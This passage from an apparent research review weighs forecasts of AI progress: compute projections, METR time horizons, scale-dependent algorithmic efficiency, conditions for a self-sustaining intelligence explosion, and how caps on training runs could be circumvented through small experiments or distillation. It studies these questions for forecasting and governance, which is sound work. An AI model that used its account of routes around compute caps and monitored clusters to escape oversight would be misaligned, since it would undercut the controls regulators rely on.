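Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029–2030. In this scenario, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

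The model predicts that AI agents will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives a year late, in 2030, while one due in 2034 arrives six years late, in 2040. A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% one, so a slowdown causes a longer delay in reaching a given length at 80% than at 50%.

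Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which each increase in compute helps less than the last, as the levelling off in their data suggests. This lengthened the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability from 2 years to 7.

Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives labour a weight of about two thirds, although the study it cites estimated two thirds for compute. Swapping the weights only raises the reduction to about 47%. The growth rate of staff matters more than the weights. If compute had been growing 4.1× a year and staff tripled each year, with labour still weighted at two thirds, the reduction would be about 36%.

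The scale rule also implies a proportional slowdown. Substituting it into the equation for time horizons gives $g_Y = \varepsilon(1+s)\,g_C$, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. With the growth rates in the common example, the calendar rule predicts a fall of only 28%. Data on time horizons could therefore help to rule out the calendar rule, but can't be used to tell whether compute matters because it is used for experiments or because it makes frontier runs larger. The comparison within model families can't settle this either, because it would fit any theory with a constant $\varepsilon$.

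### Faster growth since 2024

The derivation depends on steady past growth, but more recent data cast doubt on that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the true doubling time may be somewhat longer.

A doubling time of 89 days means time horizons grew about 2.2 times as fast as over the whole period. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute must also have doubled 2.2 times as often, growing about 22× a year instead of 4.1×. The figures for computing capacity show nothing close to that.

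Faster algorithmic progress alone can't plausibly fill the gap. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of $\varepsilon$ and training compute growing 4.1× a year, efficiency would have to improve about 130× a year. More likely, $\varepsilon$ has changed or an input outside the model has grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 use more compute when answering questions, which an equation based only on training wouldn't capture. Developers have also trained recent models more directly on the kinds of software tasks that METR tests.

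This makes the projected delays less reliable, particularly for the nearer milestones. o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, so reaching one month (about 167 working hours) takes roughly eight doublings. At the older doubling time of 218 days, that is 4.8 years after o1's release in December 2024, or late 2029. At 89 days it is two years, and at four months it is still less than three. At either of these faster rates, one-month tasks at 50% reliability would arrive before OpenAI's projected slowdown began, so the slowdown would not delay them.

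Milestones that remain out of reach in 2028 could still face long delays. The recent acceleration shows that time horizons can grow faster than compute alone would predict, but it doesn't show that they would keep growing if compute growth slowed. If developers got the extra growth by spending much more compute on reasoning and reinforcement learning, a chip shortage would limit that growth too. It may be hard to tell whether the faster trend continues, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

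### The rules in two forecasting models

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) uses a version of the research rule in which the input is money. The growth rate of software efficiency $S$ depends on annual spending on software research, $I$:

$$g_S = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda} \times \frac{\log S_{\max} - \log S}{\log S_{\max} - \log S_0}$$

Efficiency starts at $S_0 = 1$ and initially doubles each year. The last factor imposes a ceiling, $S_{\max}$, which the paper calls highly speculative. The paper's table of default values gives 10,000, while its text gives 100,000. Once efficiency has risen 100-fold, a ceiling of 10,000 makes it grow half as fast as it would without a ceiling.

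The other defaults in the text are $\lambda = 0.14$ and $\phi = 0.32$, which imply a return to research spending of about 0.44. Even without the ceiling, spending would have to grow about 5× a year to keep efficiency doubling annually. If spending grew only 1.5× a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to about 1.2× a year, close to the scale rule's 1.15×. The fall would be slow, though, and efficiency would still rise about 13-fold in the first five years.

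GATE treats spending on chips and spending on software research as separate choices, so a slowdown in compute doesn't automatically slow research spending. The model bases its estimate of current software spending on researchers' salaries. If chips became harder to buy, a company could in principle put more money into research and keep efficiency growing, but that is optimistic if the research itself needs chips.

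Gundlach and colleagues list GATE among forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains regardless of the amount of compute. The description is only partly fair, since efficiency in GATE responds to research spending and slows near its ceiling. But they are right about scale, because GATE multiplies all compute by the same efficiency factor. The GATE paper acknowledges that this ignores how improvements may vary with the size of the run.

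The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, also uses a research rule. In the December 2025 version, software progress depends on coding labour, experiment compute and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, ideas get harder to find as software improves. The model combines software progress and training compute into effective compute, and uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding.

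In this model, slower growth in compute or labour can push time horizons below their trend, while AI systems that speed up research can push them above it. Automating more coding helps less as the company runs short of compute for experiments, but better research taste can make each experiment more useful. In most of the simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI, so the model's forecast depends heavily on how much research can achieve with limited compute.

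The model doesn't include a shift towards research that needs less compute. One of its developers thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labour might make that shift, and adjusts his own forecast towards faster progress partly for this reason. The scale rule suggests adjusting towards slower progress, because experiments that use less compute wouldn't replace gains that appear only in larger training runs.

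## What each source implies when compute is fixed or capped

If training compute stops growing, because chips run short or governments limit the size of training runs, further progress in training has to come from better algorithms. Forecasters also study this case to find out whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research speed up progress enormously without extra chips. Such an explosion is much less likely if new algorithms need larger training runs to be useful.

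### Two equations for capability

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple equations for the capability of a model. In this section, $C$ stands for capability, $T$ for training compute and $A$ for the quality of the algorithms that researchers have found. The usual equation is

$$C = A \cdot T$$

Doubling the quality of the algorithms always doubles capability, however large or small the training run. The alternative is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence:

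$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

While $A$ is smaller than $T$, the two equations give the same result. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at $T^2$ until compute grows.

The units are arbitrary. Suppose training compute stays at 1,000 while algorithms keep improving:

| Algorithm quality, $A$ | Capability if $C = A \cdot T$ | Capability if $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$ |
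|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 1 million |

The last two improvements are useless at this amount of compute, but they would matter as soon as the company bought more chips. If $A$ were 100,000 and compute rose tenfold, capability would rise from 1 million to 100 million, whereas the usual equation predicts only a tenfold rise. A long halt in compute growth could therefore build up a stock of unused algorithms, and capability would improve unusually fast in the first larger runs after the halt.

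Past data may not show which equation is right. Forecasters usually calculate $A$ by dividing capability by training compute. If algorithms had always been ahead of compute in the second equation, that calculation would give $T$, so efficiency would seem to improve exactly as fast as compute grew.

Real methods are less extreme than this. In the earlier invented example, the gain grew as compute to the power of 0.54 rather than 1, and some methods help at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a long limit on compute might lead researchers to look for methods that suit small runs.

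### When progress sustains itself

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. But new gains also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

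$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research, as before. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The condition follows from the research equation, $g_A = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If both elasticities are constant and nothing else changes, research effort grows as $A^{\rho}$, where $\rho = \varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$. Substituting this gives

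$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda\rho - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up as $A$ rises only if $\lambda\rho$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same condition.

Suppose the three terms multiply to 0.8. A 10% improvement in algorithms then eventually leads to enough extra research to add another 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero, but the loop raises the total to about 50%. If the terms multiply to 1.2, each round adds more than the last.

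AI systems could therefore automate all AI research without causing progress to accelerate. In this model, an intelligence explosion happens only if the machines' contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of the research, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one.

Besides improving training algorithms, AI systems could make the software for running models more efficient. The same chips could then support more AI systems doing research, which creates a second loop even if training compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is currently weak, because METR's agents soon stopped finding improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun.

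Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed if AI makes a lot of money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines improvements in technology with the investment that economic growth pays for. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. Scale-dependent algorithms would be less of an obstacle in that case, because compute grows too.

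### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues check their condition with rough estimates. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and define $C$ as $e^{\text{ECI}}$.

They assume a return to research of 1 and set $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ to 6.5, the number of ECI points that models gain when training compute rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The condition then requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to be at least $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

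To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over the same period.

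The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their own productivity, and researchers' work is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold rise in its productivity only doubles research effort, an increase of about 4% per point. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong divisor.

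The latest models, however, could be much closer to the threshold than the average suggests. If the first eight points raised productivity by a factor of 1.4 and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold rise, the recent gain would average 14% a point. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit of each point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

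### What scale dependence does to the estimate

The assumed return of 1 depends on attributing all of the threefold yearly rise in efficiency to research. If larger training runs caused part of that rise, the return at fixed compute is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× at frontier scale, based on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. Repeating the calculation with different rates changes the threshold a lot:

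| Yearly efficiency growth due to research | Return to research | Required rise in research productivity per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |

The 10× in the top row is Anson Ho's best guess for all training. It would put the threshold below the estimated 9%, while the bottom row would put it far above. All four thresholds are based on research effort growing threefold a year. If it is growing faster because companies now run many more AI agents, every threshold should be higher.

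The value of 6.5 is also uncertain because it measures the benefit of more training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same benefit. That assumption holds when $C = A \cdot T$. But in the alternative equation, once $A$ exceeds $T$, raising compute by 1% raises capability by 2%, while better algorithms have no effect. A forecaster who used the measured benefit of compute would then conclude that the loop was unusually strong when it had stopped working.

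The condition for capability, as opposed to efficiency, has a fourth term for any change in $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues guess that this term is close to zero, because models have gained ECI points at a fairly steady rate as compute has multiplied. They acknowledge that this steady rate, too, is weak evidence about algorithms if progress depends on scale. Researchers would have to measure efficiency gains at several fixed amounts of compute to separate the effect of algorithms from that of scale.

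### Why the past may be a poor guide

Forethought argues that scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of progress at fixed compute.

The case for lowering it comes from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. They estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if the reference amount of compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold if it stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, which is growth of about 3.5× and 1.9× per year.

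Most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Interpolating between the paper's estimates puts that change at about 60× for $10^{18}$ FLOP. The remaining improvements would account for about 2.6×, a doubling time of nearly six years. Anyone who expects the 13-month rate to continue is therefore assuming that researchers will find another improvement as large as the Transformer. Later versions of the paper lowered the estimate of the total gain, so the exact doubling times are out of date, but the difference between small and large models remains.

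The case for raising the forecast is that larger runs may make new pools of methods available. If so, the methods researchers found with small runs may not resemble the ones they will find with large runs. A company that stopped growing its runs at $10^{32}$ FLOP might find many improvements that nobody could have found at $10^{27}$. Forethought thinks this could make a software intelligence explosion more likely, despite the slower historical rate.

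Two analogies from Forethought give reason to think that scale creates new opportunities. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but people can do many calculations that no other primate can. Organising 10,000 people well also probably brings larger gains than organising ten. The analogies don't show how quickly AI researchers would find these opportunities.

If compute stopped growing today, most methods that need much larger runs would remain unavailable, so the lower historical rate would be the better starting point. If growth stopped only after several more orders of magnitude, that rate would come from runs far smaller than those then in use, and a forecaster should be much less confident in it. Josephson considers only the case with the lower rate when he argues that advances requiring a lot of compute make a software explosion less likely.

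### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

One analyst modified the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow a takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from automating research to far surpassing people. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and the training of frontier models. The analyst compared this case with a company whose compute and labour stop growing at the same moment but don't shrink.

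Most forecasting models multiply all the training compute used so far by today's algorithmic efficiency. That causes trouble after a sudden cut. Cutting past compute tenfold would wrongly take away the company's best model. Leaving past compute alone would let every new algorithm improve old training runs for free. The modified model avoids both problems by applying each algorithm only to later training:

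$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F \cdot A$$

Here $X$ is the effective compute accumulated so far, $F$ is the FLOP used for training per year, and $A$ is efficiency. The rate of progress is the growth rate of $X$, which is $FA/X$. A tenfold cut in $F$ therefore slows progress tenfold at first. Progress then partly recovers, because $A$ grows faster than $X$ until their growth rates are equal.

Let $N$ be the eventual slowdown and $r$ the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. When the slower company reaches a given capability, it has less training compute but better algorithms, by a factor of $10/N$. Those better algorithms make further improvements harder to find, by a factor of $(10/N)^{\beta}$. Combining the two effects gives

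$$N = r\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \left(r \cdot 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

If ideas don't get harder to find, $\beta$ is zero and the slowdown equals the factor by which research effort falls. If they get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10. If the cut reduces research effort 2.5-fold, for example, the slowdown is 5× when $\beta$ is 1 and 6.3× when $\beta$ is 2.

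Simulations with the full model gave a median slowdown of about 6×, with an 80% interval of 3.5× to 8×. A takeoff that would last one year with frozen compute would therefore last about six years with the cut. The slowdown depended little on how capable AI was when the cut happened, although the median fell to about 5× for a cut two years before AI could fully automate coding.

The analyst thinks the estimate is probably too low, because the model treats AI development as one continuous training run. Real companies sometimes have to start again, for instance to use a new architecture, and that takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. The estimate is also uncertain because the model assumes that the effect of compute on research stays proportional over a tenfold change, and because its figure for that effect comes from asking AI researchers.

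It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If the cut makes training runs ten times smaller, and efficiency varies with compute to the power of 0.54 as in the earlier example, existing algorithms become about 3.5 times less effective, so training starts out 35 times less productive rather than 10 times. With $r$ at 2.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the slowdown rises from 5× to about 9×.

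Stopping compute growth has a smaller effect than cutting compute, particularly if automated research is close. In one run of the AI Futures model, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delayed fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it two years later delayed automated coding by only about one year, although the next step, to superintelligence, took 4 years instead of 1.3. A company keeps its existing chips during a freeze, so if little research remains, it can finish fairly quickly.

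### Caps on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The limit would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

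The limit is well below the compute developers now use for training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about $5\times10^{24}$. Mohri and colleagues use an estimate of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs, which is 500 times the limit. Developers would need algorithms 500 times as efficient as today's to match those runs legally.

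How soon they could get there depends on what drives efficiency. The table uses the rules and growth rates from the previous section, and assumes that efficiency growth settles immediately:

| Source of efficiency gains | Yearly growth under the cap | Time until a legal run matches today's largest |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar rule | 3× | 6 years |
| Research rule, with staff and experiment compute still tripling | 3× | 6 years |
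| Research rule, with staff tripling but experiment compute frozen | 1.7× | 11 years |
| Past rate at $10^{18}$ FLOP | 1.9× | 10 years |
| Scale rule | None | Never |

If only the size of each run were capped, then under the research rule a company could divide its chips among many smaller experiments and keep improving its algorithms at the same rate. If both staff and experiment compute stopped growing, progress would slow substantially. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, efficiency would rise only about 12-fold in ten years, unless AI systems took over more of the research.

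Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, partly because they expect algorithms to keep making small runs more capable. Forethought accepts this reasoning if efficiency improves 3× a year at every scale. But if most past gains depended on larger runs, the 3× figure is too high for runs that can't grow. A compute cap would then stay effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research.

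That argument weakens the case for research restrictions but doesn't remove it. If algorithms kept improving at the past rate for $10^{18}$ FLOP, the cap would still lose most of its effect in a decade. The cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP is also a million times larger than $10^{18}$, so developers could use many scale-dependent methods without exceeding it. It would block only the extra benefit those methods give in larger runs.

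Research would also be harder to police than large training runs, because a limit on hardware can prevent a large secret run but not the small experiments that lead to many new methods. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, but they could repeat all the experiments reported in the Transformer paper in under two hours. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than $10^{21}$ FLOP, which the same chips could do in under two days.

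*Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with a much looser cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP. The largest pretraining runs could double in size before reaching it. If efficiency then improved 3× a year at every scale, a run at the cap would be equivalent to more than $10^{29}$ FLOP of today's training within five years. Under the scale rule, it would still be equivalent to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

The same proposal counts the teacher's compute towards the total for any distilled model. Otherwise, a developer could copy abilities from a frontier model into a small one and stay far below the limit. The proposal also caps the compute used to run models at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, because a limit on training would not stop developers from using more compute to answer questions.

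### Growing compute while slowing algorithms

*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, takes the opposite approach. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought describes a path in which the largest training runs grow from $10^{26}$ FLOP now to $10^{32}$ in 2035, while algorithmic progress slows. On this path, compute would grow about 4.6× a year, slightly faster than the historical rate for notable models.

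If gains depended only on research, regulators could in principle slow them by restricting experiments, but gains that depend on scale are harder to prevent. Suppose an undiscovered method only breaks even with current ones at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its gain in compute efficiency grows as compute to the power of 0.35. At $10^{32}$ FLOP, it would be 126 times as efficient as current methods. Even an implementation that lost 90% of that gain would be almost 13 times as efficient, so researchers would almost certainly notice it.

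Forethought concludes that limits on algorithmic progress would be less effective while compute kept growing. That seems right for methods that researchers can test with little compute once they know what to look for. It is less clear for methods that need a full-sized run, because the plan depends on close supervision of large computing clusters.

The extra compute would also make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. In the second capability equation, improving algorithms helps most when compute is ahead of them. With $T$ at 1 million and $A$ at 1,000, capability is 1 billion. If companies abandoned the limits and raised $A$ to 1 million, capability would rise a thousandfold without any new chips.

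According to the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the accumulated compute would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, so one that would have taken a year could take a day.

A reply in the discussion objects that compute isn't the only input, and that some steps take time no matter how many chips a company has. The survey answers behind *AI 2027* also imply a smaller effect. With the combined exponent of about 0.75 for experiments and automated researchers, 600 times the compute would make research about 120 times faster. The exponent is little more than a guess for such a large change, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments very little time to react.

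### Developers with little compute

When a gain is the same at every scale, a small developer benefits as much as the leader. A developer that can afford only $10^{23}$ FLOP would match today's $10^{26}$ FLOP models in about six years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or 17 years at 1.5×. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods.

Scale-dependent methods favour developers with the most compute. In the earlier example, where a method breaks even at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain is about 490× for a developer training with $10^{23}$ FLOP and about 20,000× for one training with $10^{26}$. The larger developer gets about 40 times as much from the same algorithm, so publishing the method wouldn't close the gap.

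Small developers can also learn from larger models, but someone has to train those models first. If a cap stopped new frontier models, small developers could keep copying abilities from existing ones, where the rules allowed it, until little was left to copy. After that, they would depend on methods that work at their own scale.

A cap would still improve the position of developers with small budgets relative to the leaders. A developer whose budget limits it to $10^{23}$ FLOP now has a five-thousandth of the compute used in the largest pretraining runs. Under the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have a tenth of the legal maximum, and a good idea that worked in small runs could put it ahead.
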